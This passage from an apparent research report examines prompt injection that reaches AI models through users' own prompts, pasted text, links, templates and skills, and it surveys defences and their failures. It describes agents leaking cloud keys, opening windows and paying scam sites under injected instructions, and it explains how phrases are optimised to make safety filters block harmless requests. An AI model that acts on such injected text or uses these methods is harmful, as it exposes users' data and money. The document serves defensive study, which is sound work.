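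Zheng and colleagues also offer their protective settings as a skill. This saves the user work, but it requires people who cannot judge an add-on to install another. They have not yet studied whether non-technical users follow the advice or whether it prevents harm. Their simplest suggestion, to run OpenClaw from an ordinary user account instead of an administrator's, limits the damage even if the user picks the wrong plugin.

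### Results for newer models

Anthropic's latest figures for pages with injected instructions are much better. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in its tests of agents were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0%.

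VentureBeat had reported a rate of 31% for Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 before its safeguards engaged, so safeguards around the model may explain some of the improvement. A true success rate of about 2% could also produce zero successes in 129 scenarios, even for attacks exactly like those tested. Other developers publish less. VentureBeat found one injection test in OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 and none in Google's for its Gemini 3 models.

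Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested indirect injection across several model families and found an average success rate of 19.6%. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the attacks and its successor GPT-5.4 followed 12.6%, but the small GPT-5-Nano followed only 8.4%. These models all predate mid-2026, so the results neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's figures for Opus 5.

The scam success rates of 11% to 35% in *ScamWorld* are well below the 67.5% in *When Bots Take the Bait*. Some of that difference may be progress, but the agents, pages and definitions of success also differ, and nobody appears to have run the same scams on both generations of models. In *CredLeakBench*, models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna still gave account details to phishing pages.

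No published test of malicious skills appears to cover a model released since mid-2026. The most recent results give little reason to assume that better resistance to attacks in web pages carries over to skills. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that models that resisted all 140 handwritten injections in a browser could still fail when the attack came in a coding skill. GPT-5.4 failed in 227 of 340 runs, or 66.8%. That figure covers six of the study's 54 skill templates. It shows what a capable attacker could achieve and doesn't measure how dangerous the skills in public stores are.

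*SkillHarm* (2026) found attack success rates of up to 86.3%. OpenAI's Codex agents were the most vulnerable, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 was the least. Many attacks failed only because the agent never opened the poisoned file. When it did, the success rate was considerably higher, even for Opus 4.7. An agent that gets better at finding and using its skills could therefore become easier to attack through them, unless it also gets better at judging what they contain.

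## What the user stands to lose, and who is held responsible

An attacker who gets a user to deliver a prompt can obtain private data or money, take control of an account, influence the user's decisions, or interrupt a service the user needs. How much the user loses depends largely on what the assistant can access and what it may do without asking.

### Four kinds of loss

*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks on users by which of three security properties they break. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the exchange with the model, and eavesdropping breaks it. Integrity means that nobody alters the exchange, and tampering with a prompt or a response breaks it. Availability means that the user can reach the model when needed. An attacker can break it by blocking a prompt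 or a response, or by bloating the prompt so that the answer becomes too long to use.

In this scheme, the attacker intercepts the traffic between the user and the model, or runs a fraudulent service that forwards it. Prompt injection is listed separately, as an attack on the model. The scheme therefore doesn't cover users who tamper with their own prompts by pasting in a stranger's text, although the losses can be the same. In one of its examples, an attacker alters a lawyer's request for precedents so that the model supplies fictional cases. A template that the lawyer copied from a forum could have the same effect without any interception.

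Integrity is also a broad category, since it covers both a slanted recommendation and an unauthorised payment. The table below sorts the losses by what the attacker gains. "Observed" means someone carried out the attack on real users outside a test, and "demonstrated" means researchers made the attack work.

| Attacker's gain | Permission or habit that makes it possible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
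| Private data | Access to mail, files or past chats; running a prompt or opening a link unchecked | Demonstrated on commercial products |
| Money or account actions | A browser with open logins; automatic approval of actions | Demonstrated in test accounts and on rebuilt scam sites |
| Distorted advice | Assistant memory; reading a summary instead of the original | Attempts observed, effect on answers demonstrated, effect on decisions hypothetical |
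| Loss of service | Using the same prompt template for every request | Demonstrated in tests |

Reprompt and similar attacks showed that one click can expose private data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test that came closer to a real theft, because the person had been tricked into delivering the prompt. In February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee asking them to run a prompt in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the prompt looked like routine instructions. One of its steps was for Claude to read a file of cloud login keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

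The employee ran the prompt. In 25 repeated runs, Claude sent the keys 24 times. That rate applies to a single prompt that someone has already agreed to run. Anthropic does not say how many employees the researcher approached, so the exercise doesn't show how often people would agree.

People who investigate an attack can also spread it by accident. When Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read those messages. The staff then added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

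The evidence on money and account actions comes from tests in which no user lost anything. Agents paid deposits on scam sites rebuilt for *ScamWorld*, and an agent in a logged-in browser posted a false confession. Reports about the original scam sites describe real victims who were deceived themselves, not people whose agents paid for them. The observed attempts to distort advice are the promotional prompts that Microsoft counted.

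One observed loss fits none of the four categories. Hidden text that reviewers passed to a model gave its author evidence that they had used one, and ICML penalised them for it.

### How one study rated the risk

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates 14 possible harms to users of Google's Gemini assistants. The attacks were indirect injections, delivered through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The ratings are still useful here because the harm depends mainly on what Gemini can do once it follows the attacker's text.

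In one demonstration, the title of a calendar invitation contained the instruction. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the title into the conversation. When the user then thanked Gemini, it opened the windows in the user's apartment through a connected home system.

The researchers adapted their method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored each harm's impact on the user's finances, daily operations, safety and privacy, and kept the worst score. For example, a loss of more than $10,000 counts as critical, and so does the theft of emails or live video.

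For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The scores cover the equipment, expertise and knowledge an attacker needs, the preparation time, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop, a competent hacker, the victim's email address and less than a day's work, and worked whenever the victim asked a routine question. By the paper's description, their average is

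(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a single rating.

| Harm | Initial rating | Rating with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Live video of the user, opened windows, stolen emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stolen meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive replies, boiler switched on, lights switched on or off, user's location revealed | High | Low |
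| Unwanted promotion, altered calendar, unwanted download | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although ten of the 14 harms it lists would be 71%. The worm is also less well established than the other harms, because the paper describes it as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often it happens. Because the score is an average, it can understate the effect of a condition that could defeat the whole attack. Suppose the victim had to paste the text, and the score for the victim's part fell from 2 to 0. Having to paste might stop the attack on most people, but the average would fall by only a third of a point, to about 2.2. That still counts as "likely", and the same ten harms would still rate high or above.

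The method probably also underrates distorted advice. In one demonstration, Gemini recommended that the user invest in a crowdfunding project. The researchers rated the financial impact as negligible, which is right only if the user ignores the recommendation. They rated disinformation lowest of all. In the paper's text, they describe its effect on the user as minor, which would make it a medium risk under their matrix, but in the table of results they list the effect as negligible.

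To estimate the remaining risk, the researchers assumed that Google had added a set of defences, such as stricter separation between the assistant's components. They judged that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. The new average is

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17,

just under the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six scores would bring the average to 1.33, and the six harms now rated medium would return to high. An attacker who needed only ordinary hacking skills, for instance, would be enough to add that point.

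Google told the researchers that it had deployed several defences, including more confirmations for sensitive actions, and had tested them internally. The researchers did not repeat the attacks against the improved system, and the lower ratings rest on their assumptions about a future attacker.

### A template that blocks every question

An attacker can also cut a user off from a service by making its safety filter reject harmless requests. The filter is often a separate model that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model answers. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed how a few words in a prompt template can trigger such a filter almost every time.

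Their example uses AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models. The application solves maths problems with Meta's Llama 3 model, and Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 checks the requests. Users can set a template, which is text that the program adds to each question.

Suppose a student finds a template in an online article that promises better answers. The template contains the attacker's phrase, a short and meaningless run of ordinary English words. The student saves the template and types in an algebra problem. AnythingLLM combines the two, Llama Guard 3 labels the request unsafe, and the service rejects it. Rewording the problem rarely helps, because the template adds the phrase to every version. In the researchers' test, almost all requests failed.

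Zhang and colleagues also describe attackers who change the template by exploiting a software flaw. In that case the user does not deliver the malicious input, but the filter responds in the same way.

To find the phrase, a program starts with a harmful request that the filter rightly rejects. It replaces and deletes words, and keeps versions that still trigger the filter but are shorter and look less harmful. Let F be the filter, with F = 1 for "unsafe" and F = 0 for "safe", and let t be the user's own harmless request. The attacker wants a phrase a for which

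F(t) = 0 but F(t + a) = 1

for as many different requests t as possible. The success rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter rejects.

When the program could inspect Llama Guard 3's internals, it found phrases of ordinary English words, averaging about 30 characters, that made the filter block 97.4% of requests. The phrases worked best at a fixed place in the request, and a template can put them there every time. With the phrase at a random position, the original Llama Guard rejected 53.5% of harmless requests, its successor 79.6% and Llama Guard 3 83.5%, so the newer filters were easier to trigger.

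The attack was much weaker against OpenAI's models, which refuse requests because of their own training. The program could see only these models' replies, not their internals. At best, it made GPT-3.5 refuse 52.7% of harmless requests and GPT-4o 15.5%. The lack of access explains only part of the difference, because under the same restriction the program still caused Llama Guard 3 to block more than 85% of requests. Phrases optimised for Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect on GPT-4o, with a success rate of 0.7%.

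The researchers tried two existing defences on the filters. Both made the attack succeed less often, but the filters then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, and current filters may respond differently.

The attacker gains no data or money directly, so the likely motives are sabotage or harm to a competitor. Derner and colleagues point out that blocked responses can make a model seem unreliable, and a student who is refused help with algebra problems would probably blame the service. Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many failed requests to check each step between their question and the model. The student's quickest test is to remove the template.

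### Whether people notice

Most research on these attacks measures what the model does and leaves out the user. Ryu and colleagues' participants mostly missed the altered code, and hundreds of ICML reviews still contained the planted phrases, but no one in either study was asked to look for instructions in a prompt.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows.

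The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are presumably harmless and users should approve them. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% and someone who clicked "yes" every time would approve 100%. The share of malicious requests that users approve would be more useful, but Anthropic does not give it.

Experienced users let Claude act without asking for permission about twice as often as new users do. They also interrupt it more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to supervise a long task, but it offers little protection against a theft that takes one step, like the one in Anthropic's exercise.

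None of the work on pasted or pre-filled prompts described so far measured how many people notice the attacker's instruction before pressing Enter. Researchers could test this with a harmless instruction and tell participants about it afterwards.

The evidence on manipulated answers has a similar gap. Nassi and colleagues argue that people may enter a password more readily on a page linked by Google's assistant than on one linked in a text message, because they trust the assistant. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how often anyone acts on a manipulated answer.

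### The user's name in the log

If Anthropic's exercise had been a real theft, the conversation log would have recorded an employee telling an agent to read the company's keys and send them away. The email with the attached prompt would have been the employee's best evidence of what happened.

A user who copied the text from a web page will find it harder to prove that someone else wrote it, because the page may have changed since and the log doesn't record the copying. A pre-filled link can leave evidence in the browser's history, but Rovo did not mark chats that began from such a link, so an employer who looked only at the chat would have had no reason to check the history.

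An application that recorded where pasted text came from would help honest users. It would also make it harder for an employee who deliberately stole data to maintain that they had pasted the instruction by mistake. Without such a record, an investigator has to rely on the user's account and whatever evidence survives outside the chat.

The logs could also affect how a provider treats the user's account. A template like the student's would produce a long series of requests labelled unsafe, which the provider might mistake for deliberate abuse. It is unclear whether any provider has suspended an innocent user for this reason, or how a court would treat someone who unknowingly submitted a malicious prompt.

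### What companies pay researchers to report

Software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. The programmes' rules show which problems a company wants reported, but they do not determine who is legally liable, and a company can fix a flaw without paying a reward for the report.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. It generally excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and Microsoft applies the same exclusion to Microsoft 365 Copilot. On *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2024), Andrew Paverd of Microsoft explained that an injection that can harm other users needs immediate attention, while one that only makes the AI behave slightly differently may not qualify for a reward.

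User-driven injection harms someone other than the attacker, so it passes this test. But Microsoft's rules also exclude flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". A single click evidently does not count as extensive, because Microsoft patched Reprompt and rated CoSnitch critical. It is unclear from the rules whether copying and pasting counts. A researcher might have to show that ordinary people would paste the text, which most studies have not measured.

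Google's rules for rewarding bug reports also refer to the victim's part in an attack. According to Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, Google's earlier criteria covered injections that are invisible to victims and change their accounts. A prompt the user can see would not fit that description. SecurityWeek reports that Google's later programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, and up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* summarises that programme and includes a category for lasting manipulation of an AI system "without significant user interaction". A memory planted through one click might qualify, depending on what Google considers significant.

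In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided that this works at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not mention whether the victim pasted the text, so a pasted prompt could qualify. However, the threshold excludes attacks that could still do a great deal of damage. Fu and colleagues' readable prompt produced a working link in 44% of conversations with LeChat. A prompt with that success rate would not qualify, even though a thousand people who pasted it would send out about 440 links.

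Anthropic's May 2026 rules exclude social engineering, including phishing, and problems with a model's content and responses. On a strict reading, an outside researcher would earn nothing for the exercise with the employee, because it relied on a phishing email and on Claude following a prompt. But Anthropic applies the rules at its discretion, and it accepted Luz's report of the pre-filled link and fixed the flaw, even though that attack also required deceiving a user.

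It has been unclear before whether a problem is a matter of model behaviour or a security flaw. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's account. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic closed the report as a model safety issue, then told him after he published that the flaw was in scope. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* adds that Anthropic advised users to monitor Claude's sessions and stop any unusual activity. Under that advice, the user has to notice and stop any upload that other defences miss, though it may finish within seconds.

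Microsoft and Anthropic both list denial of service among their exclusions. These exclusions are usually meant to stop researchers from overloading a company's servers, but their wording could also cover a template that blocks one user's requests.

Companies sometimes pay researchers more for finding attacks that require less from the victim. At a live hacking event, Microsoft doubled its rewards for injections that took a user's data without any user interaction. This makes sense because such attacks can reach more people. But it also gives researchers less reason to look for attacks that depend on the user pasting malicious text, so public reports may understate how many of those exist.

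### User or provider

The attacker is to blame in all of these cases, but victims can rarely find the attacker, and someone has to bear the loss. One argument for holding users responsible is that they can tell where a prompt came from, while the provider receives a single message under the user's name. Anthropic observes that a human contractor would have carried out the phished employee's script just as Claude did. Making providers pay for every harmful pasted instruction would also give them a reason to make their models ignore pasted instructions in general, including the many that users want followed.

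Users also choose some of the risks. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other programs on the computer may then run those files. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, the user who switches the mode on is responsible for this risk. That is reasonable for a programmer who understands the setting, but less convincing if the user turned it on to stop the product's repeated requests for permission.

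Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that current language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that nobody can block prompt injection as a class. If specialists cannot reliably stop these attacks, it is unreasonable to expect ordinary users to do so by reading carefully, which is a reason to hold the provider responsible instead. Nassi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because most users are not security experts and may not understand the permissions they grant. The researchers therefore left out of their risk estimate any defence that depends on a user pressing "cancel" in time.

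A model's vulnerability to these attacks is an unsolved problem and does not by itself make the provider negligent. But the provider decides whether to connect the model to a mailbox, whether a link can send it a prompt, and which actions need approval. These decisions determine how much the user can lose in a successful attack.

Anthropic designs its products for users with different abilities. Claude Code first relied on permission requests because its typical user is a programmer who can judge a command. Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic thinks they should not have to make that judgement, so it runs the agent's code in a closed environment that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The phishing exercise suggests that expertise doesn't always protect users, since the person who ran the prompt worked at an AI company.

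A fair division of responsibility would depend on what the user could have known before acting. A user who runs a stranger's prompt that plainly tells the model to send away login keys bears some of the responsibility. A user bears much less if a single click sent the prompt immediately or the message box hid part of it, because the provider decided what the user could see. A user who runs an unreadable jumble of text from a marketplace falls in between, because the text looks odd but doesn't reveal what it will do.

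At work, the employer is also partly responsible, because it usually decides which files and accounts an employee's agent can reach. An employee who pastes a malicious prompt may have made a small mistake, but the size of the loss depends on access that someone else granted.

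## Defences in the interface, the model and the tools

Suppose a user copies an article from a web page, pastes it into an assistant that can read and send their email, and asks it to email a summary to their team. A script on the page has added a sentence to the copied text, telling the assistant to find the user's latest payslip and send it to an outside address. Before any email is sent, the pasted text passes through the chat box, possibly a filter, and the model, which then calls the mail tool. A developer can put a defence at each of these points.

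### In the chat box

If a payload consists of invisible characters, the application can display them as visible symbols or delete those that ordinary text doesn't need. The Scottish flag emoji, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by a short string of Unicode's invisible tag characters. A developer can keep the strings that form real flags and remove other tag characters, with almost no inconvenience to users. These measures don't help against a payload in ordinary letters, like the sentence about the payslip.

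The application should run the same check on what the assistant writes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an attacker's instruction could make an assistant hide private data in an email draft with non-printing characters. A user who read the draft carefully before approving it could still miss them.

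Labelling pasted text deals with visible payloads too. When someone pastes into a web page, the browser notifies the page and gives it the pasted text, so the application can record which characters came from the clipboard. Let t again stand for the user's own words and a for the pasted text. Instead of the single message (user, U), the application could store two parts,

(user, t) and (quoted, a),

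where "quoted" stands for any label or data format that gives text no authority. Anna, who typed everything, and Ben, who pasted part of it, would then send different inputs, and a model could learn to treat them differently.

A label on pasted text records only how the text arrived, so if someone drafts a prompt in a word processor and pastes it in, the application will label the user's own instructions as someone else's. The chat box therefore needs a control that marks pasted text as instructions. People who found a prompt on a forum would also use that control, because they want the model to follow the prompt. Labelling protects them much less than it protects people who paste text only for the model to read.

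A pre-filled prompt contains none of the user's words, so the application should display all of it and wait for the user to send it. Someone who has bookmarked a daily prompt would then have to press one more key. The application could also keep memory and connected services off in any chat that starts from a link until the user turns them on, to limit the harm to people who press Enter without reading. Varonis advises developers to keep treating such prompts as untrusted while the assistant acts on them, because Copilot's safeguard against Reprompt covered only the first request.

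Before saving a memory, the assistant could show the user the proposed note and ask for approval. The 80 users studied by Dash and colleagues had 2,050 notes in total, so each would have answered about 26 questions on average over their entire donated history. That seems bearable, though heavy users would get many more. The application would have to ask even when the user seems to have requested the note, because a pre-filled link can contain such a request.

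The question should also include the source. "You prefer ProductivityHub for productivity advice" looks harmless, but adding "from a link on ProductivityHub's website" would make many people hesitate. ChatGPT's newer memory summary has no separate notes to approve, so the application would have to keep chats that began from a link out of the summary.

### Filters and keyword searches

A filter checks messages before the model receives them or searches stored messages afterwards. Microsoft has published a search of stored messages for companies worried about planted memories. It finds links to well-known assistants in emails, messages on Teams (Microsoft's workplace chat program) and records of what employees clicked. It then decodes the prompt in each link and looks for any of the words "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" and "cite".

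If a French teacher emails a class a link that opens an assistant with a request for a quiz on ten verbs the students have to remember by Friday, the search reports it because the link leads to an assistant and the prompt contains "remember". Someone has to read the prompt to find out that this is a false alarm.

A shop's link might ask the assistant to summarise a page and to always put the shop first from now on. Microsoft's search would miss this prompt because it contains none of the seven words the search looks for. Microsoft advises users to look for "always" and "from now on", but its search includes neither. Adding them would catch the shop's link and also flag harmless prompts, such as a request to always answer in English.

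The search also checks only two parameters, q and prompt, and cannot find text that a user copied from a web page. It can show whether employees received or clicked a known kind of link, but it doesn't block anything.

Filters built on language models judge meaning instead of matching words. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested eight defences on prompts at three levels of difficulty. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injections, had the best balance between false alarms and missed attacks. At the easy level, which used well-known attacks, it flagged 0.67% of harmless prompts and missed 3.7% of attacks. At the hard level, where each prompt mixed several tasks, it flagged 12% of harmless prompts and missed 35% of attacks.

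These rates matter because most pasted messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains a payload and a service handles 100,000 messages. At the hard-level rates, the filter catches 65 of the 100 attacks and also flags

0.12 × 99,900 = 11,988

harmless messages. Only about one alert in 185 is then real. A service that blocked every flagged message would be almost unusable, and if it only displayed warnings, users would soon learn to dismiss them.

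The researchers' own filter, also called PromptSleuth, lists the tasks in the developer's instructions and in the user's message, and raises an alarm if any of the user's tasks is unrelated to the developer's. In their tests with GPT-5 mini, it flagged 0.08% of harmless prompts and missed 0.07% of attacks. With the older GPT-4.1 mini, it flagged 14.5% of harmless prompts, mainly because it mistook tasks mentioned in the material for injected ones. A pasted exam question could cause the same mistake.

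Wang and colleagues considered a different attacker, a user who tries to make a service do something outside its purpose. A request to find a payslip would stand out in a translation service, but finding and forwarding messages is a normal task for a general assistant that handles email, so this filter is unlikely to block such a request there.

When a filter finds a malicious sentence in a long document, it can block the whole document or try to remove only that sentence. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50-page financial report that the assistant can't use if the filter discards it because of one sentence. Their program, SONAR, uses a model that scores whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. It removes sentences that don't fit the user's request, along with closely related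 neighbours, and keeps the rest. In their tests, SONAR reduced attack success rates almost to zero.

SONAR needs to receive the request and the outside text separately. If the application passes the whole pasted message to SONAR as the user's request, SONAR compares the payload with a request that already includes it, and has no outside text to clean.

### Delimiters and separate data channels

Some developers train the model itself to separate instructions from data, an approach closely related to instruction-hierarchy training. StruQ and SecAlign, two research defences, reserve special tokens to mark where the data begins and ends. Both train the model to follow instructions outside the data section and ignore those inside it. A filter removes the reserved tokens from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge a marker.

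To use such a model, an application has to put every word on one side of the marker or the other. This is easy when a developer sets the task and the user supplies only the material. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a developer described a meeting summariser that put everything the user entered into a block marked as untrusted text. The model refused to follow instructions in the block. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is older than the 2025 rule the developer was asking about, so training on that rule can't explain the result.

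In a general chatbot, the request and the payload both come from the user. If the application puts the whole message in the data section, the model should ignore the request for a summary. If it puts the whole message in the instruction section, the model has been trained to follow the payload. Separate channels therefore depend on something like the paste label, because only the application can record which words the user typed.

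Several other defences fail for the same reason. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text so the model doesn't lose track of it. If the user's message contains the payload, the application repeats that too. Spotlighting, as tested in 2025, marks trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. That trusted text would then include the payload.

MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's message. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that a tool's output caused the action. A payload that the user pasted into the message is missing from the second run, so the assistant doesn't send the payslip that time and MELON raises no alarm.

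### Attackers who adapt

Correct labels do not protect a model if an attacker can find wording that makes it ignore them. Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can try a payload, study the result and revise it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks with such adaptive attacks. The attacks came from automated search and from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the automated-search results for the prompt injection defences.

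| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

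Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful payloads didn't look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task, much like the task-aligned injections that Shapira and colleagues studied. A filter that blocked such text would also block many ordinary messages.

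The rates are not strictly comparable, because the researchers mostly tested each defence as it had originally been tested. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. The rates therefore show how often a determined attacker with good feedback succeeds, rather than how often an average malicious web page would. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

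Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, gave their attacker even more information, including the model's weights and the full text of the prompt. Their program looked for extra tokens that would concentrate the model's attention on the payload. The attack succeeded in 75% of cases against a version of Mistral trained with SecAlign and 57% against a version of Llama 3. They accept that such complete knowledge is often unrealistic. An attacker who alters copied text doesn't know what the user will ask about it, although one who writes a pre-filled link knows the whole message.

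Later results are similar but less extreme. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a version of Llama 3.1, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed rate. These attackers could observe only the outcome of each attempt.

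*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets in their prompts within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all.

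An attacker who needs a user to paste the payload can't watch the user's chat and may get only one attempt. But the attacker can open an account with the same assistant, test the payload there until it works, and then put it on a page that thousands of people copy from. Some attempts will still fail because each user's memories, settings and request will differ from the attacker's.

### Plans that trust the user's message

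Because malicious text can change a model's behaviour, some designs restrict what the model can do after it has read outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs. In one, called plan-then-execute, the assistant reads the user's message and fixes its list of actions before it opens anything else. In another, a model with access to tools leaves all reading of outside text to a second model that has no tools. In a third, the assistant writes a short program for the task and runs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, as an example of this third design.

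Suppose the assistant fetches the remote-work article itself. Before opening the page, it plans to read the article, summarise it and email the summary to the team. The page contains the sentence about the payslip, but the plan has no step for searching the mailbox or writing to anyone else. The sentence can still distort the summary, which depends on the page, but it can't add a recipient.

When the user pastes the article instead, the assistant reads the payload while making the plan. It may then add steps to find the payslip and send it to the outside address, and the system will carry them out. The safeguard against later changes doesn't help, because the attacker's steps were in the plan from the start. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute does not stop injections in the user's prompt, and mention a user who has inadvertently copied malicious text from an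 attacker's website.

| Protection | Payload in a fetched page | Payload in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Stops the theft | Fails, because the theft is in the plan |
| Separate model for outside text | Stops the theft | Fails, because the model with tools reads the payload |
| Program written in advance, as in CaMeL's design | Stops the theft | Fails if the program includes the theft |
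| No permission to read old emails | Stops the theft | Stops the theft |
| Email allowed only to the team | Stops the theft | Stops the theft |
| Approval of each email | Works if the user checks | Works if the user checks |

The first three protections depend on where the payload is, and the last three don't. The permission and the list of recipients must come from settings that the user or employer has chosen, because an attacker can influence them if the model infers them from the message.

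One of the six designs, context minimisation, does address the user's prompt. It removes the user's message once the assistant has turned it into a specific request. In a furniture shop's chatbot, for example, the model might turn a customer's message into a search for sofa prices and write the reply from the search results alone. A pasted payload could affect the search but not the wording of the reply, so it couldn't make the model add an image link. This design suits services with a narrow purpose, but it doesn't work for summarising a pasted article, because the model needs the text to write the summary.

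Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, applies similar limits to agents that browse the web. His system, INTACT, gives the model one element of a page at a time, such as a button or a paragraph, so that text in an advertisement can't lead the agent to click the site's payment button. Code outside the model then checks whether the element supports the proposed action. A heading, for instance, can't submit a form, whatever text it contains.

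INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. In tests on copies of 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past the model's planning, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. INTACT would have asked for the user's consent before carrying out any of them. Planning one element at a time disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks and made the agent slower. The tests didn't measure how many users would refuse consent.

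Iqbal assumes that the user is trustworthy and the site is legitimate. INTACT protects a user who sends an agent to a legitimate page with a malicious advertisement. If the user pastes a payload into the request, however, INTACT has no basis for treating it as someone else's words. It also doesn't protect a user who sends the agent to a fake shop, because the payment form belongs to the site and the rule about third parties doesn't apply.

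### Limits around the tools

The payslip theft requires an assistant that can read old emails, but the user only wanted to send one. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its current task requires. An assistant with permission to send but not to search could have finished the user's task without being able to find the payslip. This is less convenient, since the user has to grant access again for the next task.

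Narrow permissions can still combine in harmful ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that is only allowed to find and move files. An attacker could have it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the logged-in user is authorised to do. This is a sensible rule that protects other people from the user, for example by stopping an assistant from opening a colleague's mailbox. It doesn't stop the payslip theft, in which the user is the victim, because users may read their own payslips and send them to anyone they like.

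Limiting where data may go is more useful here, and it works whether the payload was in a page, a file or the user's own message. But in SearchLeak, AgentFlayer and Luz's attack on Claude, data left through Bing, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Anthropic's own programming interface respectively, all of which the developers had allowed. A safe list of permitted destinations would have to leave out any service through which a stranger could receive the data, including many large cloud services.

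Application code can also check the assistant's reply before the user's browser displays it. In the 2026 test of nine configurations, only a check of this kind prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets, and a few planted secrets are easier to recognise than everything private in a mailbox. Samoilenko's proposal to block all Markdown images in replies is simpler because nobody has to decide which words are private, but users would lose some harmless images.

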